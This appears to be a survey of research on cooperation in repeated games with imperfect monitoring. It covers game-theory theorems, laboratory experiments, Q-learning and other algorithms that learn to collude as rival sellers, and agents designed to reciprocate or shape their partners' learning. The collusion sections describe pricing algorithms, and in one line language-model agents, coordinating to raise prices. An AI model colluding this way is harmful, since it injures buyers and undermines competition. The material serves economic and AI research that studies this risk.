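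Real cartels have worked hard to share information. Aoyagi and colleagues cite research by Harrington and Skrzypacz on firms that fixed the prices of citric acid, lysine and vitamins. The firms shared their sales figures with one another and traded among themselves to shift profits between members.

When agents can talk freely, their signals need not meet strict conditions. *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2012) assumes only individual full rank, whereas the folk theorem for public signals also needs a pairwise condition. Sugaya's theorem covers payoffs above those of an equilibrium of the one-shot game.

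### Cooperation without communication or accurate signals

Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, went further and proved that two patient agents can sustain cooperation without communication or a public random draw. The folk theorem holds for nearly all signal distributions, provided each agent can receive enough different signals.

This result builds on periodic reviews like Radner's, which give accurate evidence about a partner even when single signals are poor. According to Jehiel and Samuelson, Matsushima and Yamamoto replaced the single rounds of a belief-free equilibrium with reviews of this kind. Their method needs independent signals, because if the signals were correlated, A could infer from its own signals how its review was going and stop trying once the result seemed settled. Sugaya extended the approach to correlated signals.

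Sugaya and Yamamoto (2020) show in *Common learning and cooperation in repeated games* how agents can exchange information without speaking. In their example, two firms enter a market without knowing how profitable it is, and each sees only its own sales. Each firm studies its sales for many rounds and then reports its conclusion through its choice of prices, which both can see. Because their sales are correlated, each firm can check the other's report against its own figures and punish a report that does not fit. Sugaya and Yamamoto also extend the result to firms that cannot see each other's prices.

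These theorems show that cooperation is possible with poor signals, but the agents would need to agree on a code and use it over very long blocks of play. A partner that did not know the code would see only strange changes in behaviour.

### How fragile are these equilibria?

In 2002, George Mailath and Stephen Morris showed that whether equilibria built for public signals can survive occasional differences in how agents read the signal depends on how long the agents remember. If their strategies use only the last few signals, a misreading soon drops out of memory, and each agent can be almost certain that the other is in the same phase of the agreement. Grim trigger has no such memory limit and can fail even when misreadings are extremely rare.

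The earlier shared signal was good with probability 0.9 if both agents cooperated, 0.5 if one defected and 0.2 if both did. Suppose A reads a bad signal and starts to defect, but thinks there is a 1% chance that B read it as good. Five good signals follow. Each is two and a half times as likely if B is still cooperating as if B is defecting too, so A now thinks there is about a 50% chance that B missed the bad signal. A may then prefer to stop the punishment and cooperate.

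*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* raises a broader objection. Agents rarely know exactly how long their relationship will last, but in the prisoner's dilemma with independent private signals that can always be wrong, only constant defection remains an equilibrium at every sufficiently high δ. Any other equilibrium makes an agent indifferent between actions at some point, and in this game that indifference depends on the exact value of δ. For example, generous tit-for-tat needs a p−q of 0.463 at δ = 0.9 but 0.439 at δ = 0.95.

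The result does not cover all games or signals, and the paper describes independence as a special property. It also gives an example of a hawk-dove game, in which backing down is the best reply to an aggressive opponent. Agents in this example can cooperate in every other round whenever δ is at least 18/23. They randomise only in the rounds between, and only by playing an equilibrium of the one-off game, so their indifference does not depend on δ.

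Misjudging δ also creates only a small incentive to defect. If B sets p−q for δ = 0.9 but A's δ is really 0.85, A gains about 0.06 points each time it defects instead of cooperating. In an approximate equilibrium, A would ignore this gain. But if A defects every round, B's average falls from 2.88 to about 0.42, well below the 1 point it would get from mutual defection. A learning agent that follows small differences in payoff could end up defecting every round.

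Heller reaches a similar conclusion from evolutionary theory in *Instability of belief-free equilibria*. Essentially no belief-free equilibrium is evolutionarily stable, because small changes in how potential opponents behave can undermine such an equilibrium. Against generous tit-for-tat, every strategy is a best reply, so an agent that stops retaliating or always defects loses nothing at first.

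Jehiel and Samuelson avoid fine-tuning by dropping the assumption that agents understand each other's strategies perfectly. Their agents, Alice and Bob, study a record of the actions, but not the signals, in earlier games between other people. Alice sorts the situations in the record by whether anyone has already defected, and calculates how often people cooperated in each class. In one example, the record contains two short games. In the first, both players cooperate for two rounds, then one defects in the last two rounds while the other keeps cooperating. In the second, both players defect in both rounds. Players cooperate in 5 of the 8 choices with no earlier defection and in 1 of the 4 choices after a defection.

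Alice assumes that Bob behaves according to these averages, so she expects him to defect more if she defects, as if he were playing grim trigger, which gives her a reason to cooperate. She stops cooperating once her own signals make it likely enough that somebody has defected. Her model is wrong, because Bob cannot see her actions and so cannot respond to them directly. Some of Jehiel and Samuelson's results hold even when signals are far from accurate. But the cooperation depends on this error, and an agent that modelled its partner in more detail might lose its reason to cooperate.

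### What people do in the laboratory

Aoyagi and colleagues compared perfect, public and private monitoring in an experiment with 206 participants at New York University. Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma in which each round had a 90% chance of being followed by another. Under perfect monitoring, participants saw each other's actions. Under public monitoring, they saw a signal of each player's action that was right 90% of the time. Under private monitoring, they saw only the signal about their partner, which was equally accurate. Average payoffs were the same in all three groups. The table covers the last four games of each session, except for the bottom two rows, which show how participants behaved after they had cooperated and Aoyagi and colleagues' estimates of their strategies.

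| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Share of lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |

Private monitoring did not lead to significantly less cooperation overall than perfect or public monitoring. Under private monitoring, some participants used lenient strategies, which do not always punish after a single bad signal. An estimated 20% kept a running tally of good and bad signals, and 10% punished permanently after three bad signals in a row. Another 27% always defected.

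These defectors may help to explain why private signals were useful. Since 39% of participants defected in the first round, a bad signal in that round correctly indicated defection about 85% of the time. Participants therefore already had reason to doubt their partners, whereas Sekiguchi's agents have to create that doubt by randomising. Generous tit-for-tat explains the results less well, because in equilibrium participants should have responded least to their partner's last move under perfect monitoring, but they responded most.

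Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2019), in *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, varied the accuracy of private signals. They divided 224 students in Tokyo into two groups, with signals that were right 90% or 70% of the time. After each round, there was a 29 in 30 chance of another. Participants cooperated in 84.5% of rounds with the more accurate signals and 59.8% with the less accurate ones.

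Kayaba and colleagues estimated that 53% of participants with accurate signals and 59% with inaccurate ones used some form of generous tit-for-tat. Only 13% of participants with accurate signals and 5% with inaccurate ones retaliated with about the strength that the equilibrium requires. With accurate signals, 29% retaliated more strongly than that and 20% more weakly, while with inaccurate signals 64% retaliated more weakly. On average, participants with accurate signals were 36.5 percentage points more likely to cooperate after a good signal than after a bad one, compared with the 23.5 points that the equilibrium requires. With inaccurate signals, the difference was 28.9 points, compared with a required 47.

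A participant who cooperated lost 10 points, and the partner gained 55. If partners responded only to the last signal, at these average rates, cooperation would have brought back about 15 points with the better signals but only 6 with the worse ones. Participants with the worse signals could have earned more by always defecting, yet they cooperated in most rounds. They may have cared about more than their own payoff, or failed to notice how weak the retaliation was.

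The two experiments found different patterns of forgiveness. Aoyagi and colleagues found strategies that wait for several bad signals, whereas Kayaba and colleagues found many that respond randomly to a single one. Part of the difference may come from the statistical method, which fits a list of candidate strategies to the data. Aoyagi and colleagues' list included none that randomise deliberately. Even with a longer list, Kayaba and colleagues attributed 37.5% of behaviour to strategies that wait for several bad signals when signals were accurate, but only 21% when they were inaccurate. The theory of review strategies suggests the opposite, since agents with inaccurate signals have more to gain from counting them.

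Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, tested whether people can use correlation between signals to catch a defector. Participants saw both signals, as if two agents with private signals had reported them honestly. Each signal was wrong 20% of the time. In one group, the two signals were always identical if both participants had chosen the same action, and independent otherwise. A mismatch therefore proved to a cooperator that the partner had defected. When only one participant defected, the signals differed 68% of the time. In the other group, the signals were always independent.

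The game continued with probability 0.8 after each round. Grim trigger based on mismatches is an equilibrium if that probability is at least 0.54, while the ordinary version with independent signals requires at least 0.81. Bao and colleagues therefore expected more cooperation with correlated signals, but among the 136 participants they analysed, cooperation rates in the last three games were 78% with correlated signals and 79% with independent ones.

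Many participants did understand the correlation. An estimated 40% punished permanently after a mismatch, and another 16% punished one round at a time. With independent signals, an estimated 76% always cooperated. After cooperating and seeing a bad signal about their partner but a good one about themselves, only 33% of participants cooperated again if signals were correlated, compared with 79% if they were independent. Correlated signals could prove that a partner had defected, so participants could no longer attribute the bad signal to chance. Since some people did defect, this led to more punishment. The experiment may understate what correlation can do, because all participants could chat for two minutes before each game, and the continuation probability of 0.8 is only slightly too low for ordinary grim trigger to work.

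## Do independent learning algorithms come to cooperate under noisy observation?

The participants in these experiments already knew what it means to retaliate or forgive. Q-learners and similar algorithms start without that knowledge, and nobody tells them to cooperate. They may still come to cooperate if each learns from its payoffs that defection brings retaliation. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from simulated markets in which the agents are rival sellers. Cooperation between sellers is collusion, which harms buyers by raising prices.

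### Q-learners in a noisy market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, put two Q-learners into a market like Green and Porter's, where firms choose how much to produce and see only the resulting price. The price equals d minus the firms' total output, and d is either 290 or 310 with equal probability. Production costs nothing, and each firm can choose any of 15 outputs between 70 and 105. In the equilibrium of the one-off game, each firm produces 100 and earns 10,000 on average. If each produced 75, they would earn 11,250 each, but a firm that raised its output to 105 while the other stayed at 75 would earn 12,600.

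A firm that produces 75 and sees a price of 140 cannot tell whether its rival also produced 75 while demand was low or produced 95 while demand was high.

Each learner's table has a row for each of the 37 possible prices and a column for each output, so the learner bases its choice on the last price alone. At first it chooses at random. Its exploration rate then falls steadily, to 14% after half a million rounds and 2% after a million. A session ends once neither learner has changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds. (At one decision a minute, a million rounds would take almost two years.)

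The table gives the average profit gain over 1,000 sessions, where 0% is the profit in the one-off equilibrium and 100% is the profit under full collusion. In the last column, d ranges from 250 to 350 and the firms choose from 27 outputs.

| What the firms see | Constant demand | Two demand levels | Five demand levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms' last outputs | 84% | 80% | 84% |
| Only the last price | 90% | 76% | 72% |

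Noise reduced collusion but did not come close to ending it. When there were two demand levels and firms could monitor each other only through the price, each firm still earned about 10,950 per round. Calvano and colleagues estimate that poor monitoring alone cost the firms about 9 percentage points with two demand levels and 17 with five.

When demand was constant, firms that saw only the price did better than firms that saw outputs, possibly because their tables were smaller, with 555 entries instead of 3,375. A learner makes about 250,000 random choices in a session, which is about 450 per entry in the small table and 74 in the large one.

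A firm that remembers only the last price cannot count rounds, so it cannot fight a price war of fixed length. If it simply punished whenever the price fell below a threshold, the low price during punishment would trigger more punishment, and the war would never end. The learners' average strategy avoids this because a firm's output rises gradually as the last price falls.

For example, suppose d stays at 300 and each firm produces 85 units, plus 3/8 of a unit for every point by which the last price fell short of 130. If one firm cheats by producing 105, the price drops to 110. Both firms then produce 92.5, which raises the price to 115, and about 90.6 in the next round, which raises it to about 119. The shortfall shrinks by a quarter each round, so the price war gradually fades. At δ = 0.95, the cheating firm gains 500 in the first round and loses about 1,220 afterwards. A fall in demand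 that lowered the price to 110 would set off the same price war, even though neither firm had cheated.

Calvano and colleagues tested what the algorithms had learned by forcing one to raise its output. The other raised its own in response, and both gradually returned to their earlier outputs. The response was weaker when demand was high, because the price then stayed within the range that low demand alone could explain. With five demand levels, the learners hardly reacted to changes among high prices but did react to lower ones, which resembles Green and Porter's threshold.

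### Punishment or incomplete learning?

High profits alone do not show that the learners deter each other from cheating. The learners may have failed to discover that cheating would raise their profits. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by the same four economists, reports that learning algorithms sometimes reach high prices even in markets designed to make collusion impossible. The paper calls such collusion spurious and examines how it depends on the way the algorithms explore.

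An ordinary Q-learner updates only its estimate for the action it has just taken. It corrects an overestimate by taking the action again, but an underestimate leads it to avoid the action, so the error can last forever once exploration has faded. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) shows how two learners' errors can become linked. When both are slow to recognise the value of the competitive action, collusion looks more attractive to each of them. This mechanism, which the paper calls spontaneous coupling, requires no threat of punishment.

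Other learning methods can also produce high prices. In the long run, a regret-minimising learner does at least as well as if it had always charged the best single price against its rival's actual prices. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that in a simple two-firm market, some regret-minimising learners can push each other's prices arbitrarily high, even though the one-off game has finite equilibrium prices. The paper also finds that learners that avoid dominated choices cannot collude. It mentions that language-model agents can collude too.

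Noise may affect which kind of collusion arises. Dou (2025) studies algorithms trading in a financial market. In some conditions, their behaviour resembles a price-trigger strategy that rational traders could sustain as an equilibrium. When random trading makes prices very noisy, no such equilibrium exists, but the algorithms still collude because of errors in learning that their own behaviour never corrects. More noise can therefore remove the basis for punishment without lowering profits to the competitive level.

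Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested for learned punishment directly. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in a market where firms choose among 15 prices and see each other's last price. On average, prices ended up two thirds of the way from the one-off equilibrium to the monopoly price. The researchers then stopped all learning and exploration.

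Forcing one firm to cut its price for a single round led its rival to lower its price in 99% of pairs, and in 98% both firms later returned to their previous behaviour. In 92% of pairs, the price cut cost the first firm more than it gained. The rival's response looks like punishment, but it is not specific to cheating, because the rival also cut its price in 94% of pairs when a firm was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level. This does not rule out punishment, since a strategy that punishes every departure from the agreed price could do the same in equilibrium.

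The return to high prices is also weaker evidence than it seems. With frozen tables, the last two prices determine the next two, so there are only 225 possible situations. In 89% of pairs, all 225 eventually led to the same price or cycle of prices, so these pairs would have returned to it after any disturbance.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso next gave the learners new partners from other training runs. On their scale, where 0 is the one-off equilibrium price and 1 the monopoly price, the average fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Agents with real punishment strategies might also fail this test if they had settled on different prices. But the average was just as low when the new partners came from pairs that had converged to the same price.

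The most informative test is whether a firm could earn more by switching to its best reply against a fixed rival. A learner should eventually find this reply if it keeps training after its rival has stopped learning. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best reply exactly and found that switching to it raised a firm's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Both firms were already playing a best reply in only one of the 1,024 pairs. The average gain was still 10.4% in five pairs trained until their strategies had stabilised.

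This is compatible with the finding that a single price cut is usually unprofitable. After the forced cut, the firm goes back to following its own table, which may contain poor choices for situations it has rarely met. A firm that planned its next moves well could profit from the same reactions by its rival. The rival's response therefore deters a brief, poorly planned deviation but often fails to deter the most profitable one.

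These results come from a market without noise and may not carry over to Calvano and colleagues' noisy market. There, low demand still occasionally produces low prices after exploration has faded, so the learners keep gaining experience of price wars. Their average strategy also responds to a higher price with lower output, so a rival that restricted its output would probably not set off a price war. But Calvano and colleagues report only what happens when a firm is forced to raise its output. Without tests using new partners and best replies, it remains uncertain how much of the extra profit in the noisy market depends on punishment.

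Meylahn and Schäfer find that learners that never stop exploring can still spend most of their time cooperating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This finding bears on the view of some critics that the appearance of collusion is due to fading exploration. The agents cooperate using win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats the last action after a high payoff and switches after a low one. After a single defection, both agents defect once and then return to cooperation.

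Meylahn and Schäfer predict how long a pair of agents will keep to a strategy from the gap between the values of its two actions. The wider the gap, the less likely chance is to reverse the order of the values. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.9, and ignoring exploration, the narrowest gap is 0.08 for win-stay, lose-shift and 0.10 for constant defection, so defection should last longer. If mutual cooperation paid 3.5 instead of 3, the gap for win-stay, lose-shift would be 0.175, and cooperation should last longer. In simulations, their rule predicted the dominant kind of behaviour with F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.95, where 1 means perfect classification. The agents in this model see each other's actions perfectly, so the only noise comes from exploration.

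### Learning by testing beliefs

Q-learning is hard to analyse when several agents use it at once, so theorists have also designed learning rules with provable results. Foster and Young proposed one in 2003 in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*. Each agent holds a hypothesis about its partner's strategy and plays an almost optimal reply to it. From time to time it tests the hypothesis against the partner's recent actions and adopts a new one if the test fails. Foster and Young proved that such agents play close to an equilibrium of the repeated game most of the time. They had shown in 2001 that rational agents may never learn to predict each other, but that result does not apply here because these agents do not optimise exactly. Both constant defection and grim trigger are equilibria of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so we cannot tell from the 2003 result whether the agents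 will cooperate.

In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) address this by making agents explore less when they expect to earn more. They divide time into long epochs, each with four steps.

1. The agents play many rounds without changing their strategies. Each strategy depends on the last L public signals.
2. Each agent decides at random whether to test its belief. The test compares how well the data fit the belief, with a small tolerance, and how well they fit the best alternative.
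3. An agent whose belief fails the test draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the agent still replaces it with probability ξ^f(V). Here V is the discounted payoff the agent expects, f is an increasing function, and ξ is a small number.
4. Each agent adopts a smooth best response to its belief, which gives better actions higher probabilities but never rules any action out.

Suppose ξ = 0.01 and f(V) is the agent's average payoff per round. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that earns 1 point per round from mutual defection has a 0.01 probability of replacing a belief that has passed its test. For an agent that earns 3 points per round from mutual cooperation, the probability is 0.01³, or one in a million.

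Wang and Wu prove that as ξ approaches zero, the agents spend almost all their time in states that meet two conditions. Every agent's belief must be accurate to within the tolerance, which makes their strategies an approximate equilibrium. Among all such states, the selected ones must maximise

minᵢ fᵢ(Vᵢ),

the lowest value of f(V) across the agents. If all agents use the same f, learning therefore favours the equilibrium in which the worst-off agent does best.

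One agent's exploration can disrupt the whole arrangement. If A draws a new belief and changes its strategy, the other agents' beliefs about A may now be wrong, and A's new belief may be wrong too. All the agents then start searching again and could end up in any other equilibrium. How long an arrangement lasts therefore depends mainly on the agent most likely to explore, which is the one with the lowest f(V). In the unequal bargain where A averages 3.2 points and B averages 2.4, B explores with a probability of about one in 63,000, so the bargain breaks down about eight times as often as equal cooperation.

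Agents can also differ in how readily they explore. If A's f is half its average payoff and B's f is its full average payoff, A explores more than B at the same payoff. This benefits A, because the rule then favours an outcome in which A averages about 3.43 and B about 1.71, provided that the agents can remember enough signals to sustain it.

Longer memory cannot lower the value of minᵢ fᵢ(Vᵢ) that the process selects. Any arrangement that works with a memory of L signals also works with L+1, because the agents can ignore the oldest signal. The extra signal may make better arrangements possible, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

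Wang and Wu apply their result to firms that choose how much to produce. If the firms are patient, remember enough signals and observe each other accurately, then under some learning parameters, every firm earns more in every selected outcome than the lowest profit any firm makes in the one-off equilibrium. If the firms are identical and can maximise their joint profit by producing equal amounts, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level.

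The proof uses a price war of fixed length, like Green and Porter's, that starts when a signal does not fit the agreement. In Calvano and colleagues' market with average demand, a firm could gain at most about 1,406 by departing from full collusion and would lose 1,250 in each round of punishment. Very patient firms with accurate signals would therefore need to remember only two rounds.

### How realistic are the conditions?

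In this result, each firm sees a separate signal of every firm's output, with errors that are usually too small to matter. These signals are much more informative than a single market price, so the theorem does not show that firms in Green and Porter's market would learn to collude.

The more general selection theorem can cover a single price in some cases. It requires signals to be identifiable, meaning that any two different strategies of the other agents lead to different signal probabilities. The price in Calvano and colleagues' market meets this condition because each firm has only one rival and knows its own output. With three firms, A, B and C, it would not, because A would see the same prices whether B restricted output and C overproduced or the reverse. A could then hold a false belief about both rivals that no test would ever reveal. In the repeated games that Wang and Wu study,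 all agents must also see the same signals, which excludes private monitoring.

Freezing strategies within an epoch keeps a learner's record from mixing its present strategy with earlier ones. This requires all agents to start and end their epochs together and keep their strategies fixed in between. Most learning algorithms, including Q-learning, instead adjust their strategies as they go along.

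The epochs may also have to be extremely long. In the prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.9, if agents may ignore gains of up to 0.1 points per round, the constants Wang and Wu give require beliefs to be accurate to less than a thousandth. With ξ = 0.01, the test's error probability can be only about 10⁻¹⁸, because errors must be rarer than any exploration that matters. An agent would need tens of millions of observations to detect such a small difference in an evenly mixed action this reliably. Proofs of this kind use loose bounds, so a practical version could probably work with fewer observations.

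Finding the right belief could take even longer. With a memory of one round and visible actions, an agent's belief consists of four probabilities, one for each outcome of the last round. If the agent draws all four uniformly at random, the chance that they are all accurate enough is at best about one in 400 billion. The theorem establishes which outcomes last once the agents find them, but not how long finding them takes. It also holds only in the limit, so at any given ξ, the agents could spend more time in many mediocre equilibria combined than in a few good ones.

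The agents also need to restart the game. They begin with no past signals and have a full memory only after L rounds. These early situations occur just once per game, so a single long game cannot provide enough data to test beliefs about them. Wang and Wu let the agents replay the opening many times with fixed strategies. This is easy in a simulation, but firms in a real market cannot replay their early trading.

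Wang and Wu acknowledge these demands and add that the agents must know how actions affect signals and payoffs. They also note that the number of histories limits the method. Two firms with 15 possible outputs each can produce 225 combinations per round, so a memory of three rounds requires a belief about more than 11 million histories, even with perfect signals. Their claim that collusion is "inevitable" applies only to firms that follow the paper's exploration rule under all these conditions.

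### Small differences with large effects

Other theorists have proved folk theorems for learning agents, which show that learning can support many different outcomes. Cartea, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion and a folk theorem from learning with bounded rationality*, study smooth fictitious play, in which agents give slightly random best replies to their opponents' past behaviour. In their version, strategies can depend on a limited number of past rounds. Their theorem holds if the agents are patient, remember enough and respond precisely enough.

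They assume perfect monitoring and a potential game, in which a single function captures every agent's gain from changing its action. The prisoner's dilemma used here is one, because switching to D always gains exactly one point. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) proves a folk theorem for a wider range of games and learning rules, including Q-learning, and considers several forms of monitoring.

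If learning can lead to many outcomes, details of the algorithm may determine which one occurs. Possnig (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, derives exact conditions under which learners in a repeated market end up at the competitive equilibrium. These conditions depend on one such detail, which is what the learners observe about the past and use in their strategies.

A slight bias towards cooperation can also have a large effect. In published simulations, two Q-learners play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2.5, 2, 1 and −0.5. Each keeps only one value estimate for cooperating and one for defecting, updates them from its own payoffs, and never stops exploring. Without a bias, both agents cooperate in 16% of rounds. If each treats cooperation as worth 0.04 points more than its estimate, both cooperate in 74% of rounds. An agent that gave up its bias would earn 1.56 points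 per round instead of 1.74, so neither has a reason to do so.

This kind of bias also helps when payoffs are noisy. In a similar game with random payoffs, unbiased learners both cooperate in 23% of rounds if they share good and bad luck, but in only 8% if their luck is independent. Shared bad luck during mutual defection lowers both agents' estimates of the value of defecting, so they may try cooperation at the same time. With independent luck, one agent usually tries it alone, loses points and goes back to defecting. Independent luck is a form of private monitoring because each agent sees only its own payoff. With a bias of 0.06, the agents earn almost 1.8 of a possible 2 points per round in both cases.

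Agents that use the same learning rule may also learn at different speeds. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) simulates 2,500 agents that all play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with one another. An agent that cooperates loses 0.5 points and gives its partner 1 point. A strategy consists of two probabilities: p, the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperates, and q, the chance of cooperating after the partner defects. At each step, every agent adjusts p and q in the direction that raises its own average payoff fastest.

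Agents that all learned at the same rate ended up defecting almost all the time. When their learning rates varied around the same average, they came to play generous tit-for-tat and earned nearly the highest possible payoff for the group.

The difference depends on how strongly partners reciprocate. If an agent cooperates more often, its partner's cooperation rises by p − q times as much. Extra cooperation therefore benefits the agent only when the partner's p − q is above 0.5, the ratio of cost to benefit. The agents start with random strategies, so on average they hardly reciprocate, and everyone begins to cooperate less. Forgiveness q soon falls to its minimum. Slow learners that started with a high p still have one at this point, so cooperating with them brings a net gain. If there are enough of them, the other agents gain by cooperating and raise their own p. Forgiveness then recovers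 until p − q is about 0.5, where an agent gains nothing by changing how often it cooperates.

Wolfe and Plotkin also find that cooperation can recover from a disturbance when learning rates vary, and prove that it cannot when they are equal. Their agents sometimes make mistakes carrying out their strategies, but they know exactly how each small change in strategy would affect their long-run payoffs. Agents that had to estimate this from noisy outcomes would need many rounds for each adjustment, and their partners could change strategy in the meantime.

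## How do agents built to reciprocate handle hidden defection?

Q-learners in a market have to discover retaliation by trial and error. A designer can skip this step by giving an agent a rule for when to retaliate, or by training it with partners that make retaliation rewarding. The agent still needs evidence that its partner has defected, and when it cannot see its partner's actions, its own rewards may be the only evidence available.

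### Judging a partner by results

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, designed an agent that ignores what its partner does and looks only at its own rewards. The agent cooperates while its average reward so far is above a threshold, and defects otherwise. Let ρ_CC be its long-run average when both agents cooperate, and ρ_CD its average when it cooperates and its partner defects. The threshold is

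T = (1−α)·ρ_CC + α·ρ_CD,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an α of 0.05 gives a threshold of 2.85.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two results about the long run. If the partner always cooperates, the agent eventually cooperates for good. If the partner's behaviour keeps the agent's average below T, the partner earns no more than it would from mutual defection. Both results require that long-run averages do not depend on how the game starts.

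The rule allows small-scale cheating. A partner that defects in slightly under 5% of rounds keeps the agent's average above 2.85 and raises its own to almost 3.05. Past cooperation also offsets later defection, as it does in Capitaine and colleagues' continuous test. After 1,000 cooperative rounds, a partner can defect 53 times in a row before the agent reacts.

The proof does not cover two such agents playing each other, and an early mistake can lead both to defect permanently. Suppose B defects by mistake in round one. A's average is now 0, so A defects in round two while B cooperates. Both averages are then 2, below the threshold, so both agents defect from then on. If B makes the same mistake in round 30 instead, A's average falls only to 2.9 and neither agent reacts.

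For games of limited length, Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore let the threshold change over time and compute it by simulation. They first train two strategies by letting programs play each other. Programs that each maximise their own reward learn to defect, and programs that maximise the sum of both rewards learn to cooperate. The agent then simulates many games between two cooperators and many between a cooperator and a defector. At each time step, it replaces ρ_CC in the formula with a low percentile of its total reward in the cooperative games, such as the 10th, and ρ_CD with its mean total against the defector. With a higher percentile, the agent catches defectors sooner but punishes more unlucky cooperators.

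They tested the agent in a game called Fishery, in which two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see across it. Fish appear at random on either side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so a cooperator leaves the young fish for its partner. If few mature fish arrive, the partner may have caught them young, or few fish may have appeared. The agents kept cooperating with cooperators and with copies of themselves, and soon stopped cooperating with defectors.

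Peysakhovich and Lerer also compared their agent with one of their earlier agents, which judges the partner's actions. Whenever the partner departs from the cooperative strategy, the earlier agent estimates the partner's expected gain from the action and adds it to a running debt. Once the debt is large enough, the agent defects for long enough to cancel it.

Agents of both designs played a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2, so cooperators gently hit the ball back and forth. In a "risky" version, the opponent loses 20 points with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, so the expected loss is still 2.

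| | Standard, judging results | Standard, judging actions | Risky, judging results | Risky, judging actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with a copy of itself | 0 | −1.6 | −0.2 | −3.6 |
| Score against a defector, compared with defecting too | −4.6 | −5.2 | −12.2 | −3.1 |
| What a partner gains by cooperating instead of defecting | 3.3 | 2.6 | −5.7 | 2.5 |

In the standard version, the simpler agent does at least as well on every measure. In the risky version, the simpler agent's partner earns 5.7 points more by defecting than by cooperating. After a defector has scored five times, there is still a 59% chance that the victim has lost nothing. The games lasted 1,000 time steps, which was too short for the victim's average score to reflect the defection.

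The agent that judges actions does not have to wait for the damage, but it scores worse with a copy of itself in both versions. It also has to see what its partner does, which would be impossible across the lake in Fishery, and predict the consequences accurately. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that agents need evidence from both actions and results. They add that people also rely heavily on results. In one experiment, a person chose between a die that usually split money fairly and one that usually did not. Others responded strongly to how the die fell, even though the choice of die was better evidence of intent.

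Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, combine the two kinds of evidence in another way. During training, their agents see other agents' observations and actions but not their rewards. Each agent learns a model of its own rewards and uses it to estimate what it would have earned in another agent's place. It can then, for example, prefer outcomes in which no agent earns far more than the others.

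Judging agents by the rewards they have received so far can be unfair. In the game Clean Up, agents must clean a river, without reward, so that apples keep growing. An agent that has just cleaned seems to have done badly, although it will soon have apples to eat. Mohamed and colleagues therefore tested a version of the method that adds expected future rewards to the estimate. In Clean Up, inequality-averse agents produced more when they used these estimates than when they used the others' true rewards, and the worst-off agent earned more than twice as much. In Commons Harvest, where agents must leave some apples unpicked so that more will grow, true rewards led to higher total output. One version of the method still supported cooperation when agents could see only part of their surroundings.

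### Influencing how a partner learns

If a partner is still learning, an agent can choose its actions to influence what the partner learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. The first well-known method was LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. An ordinary learner updates its strategy as if its partner's strategy were fixed. LOLA also calculates how the agent's strategy will affect the partner's next update. For instance, if agent A became more forgiving, its partner B's next update might make B defect more often, and LOLA counts this as a disadvantage of forgiving.

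LOLA learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary learners tend to end up defecting. But it needs to know the partner's payoffs, learning rule and strategy parameters, and an agent that cannot see its partner's actions is unlikely to have this information. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) adds that LOLA depends on very noisy estimates and considers only its immediate effect on the partner's learning.

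*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DUOS, a method that needs much less, and compares it with older methods. The table shows results for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents played 50 matches of 20 rounds with each partner and could change their strategies between matches. Scores range from 0 for the worst entrant to 1 for the best.

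| Method | What it uses during play | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS | Its own payoff table and the record of play | 1.00 |
| LOLA with a fitted model of the partner | The partner's actions, both payoff tables and an assumed learning rule | 0.66 |
| SHAPER | The record of play | 0.63 |
| M-FOS | Both agents' strategies | 0.58 |
| M-FOS, history version | Its own strategy and the actions in the last match | 0.29 |
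| Reciprocator | The partner's strategy and payoffs, plus 2,048 practice matches per update | 0.16 |
| Ordinary learner | The partner's strategy | 0.15 |

M-FOS learns which strategy to use in the next match, given how its partner has been adapting. Its score halved when it saw only past actions, but in matching pennies this restricted version did better than the original. SHAPER also outscored M-FOS in the prisoner's dilemma without seeing its partner's strategy. Using the record of play well therefore seems to matter at least as much as seeing the partner's strategy directly.

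After each match, DUOS estimates how often its partner cooperated following each possible outcome of the previous round. A network then determines how DUOS adjusts its strategy. Lee and colleagues trained this network mostly against copies of itself and ordinary learners, and rewarded it for its total payoff over all matches.

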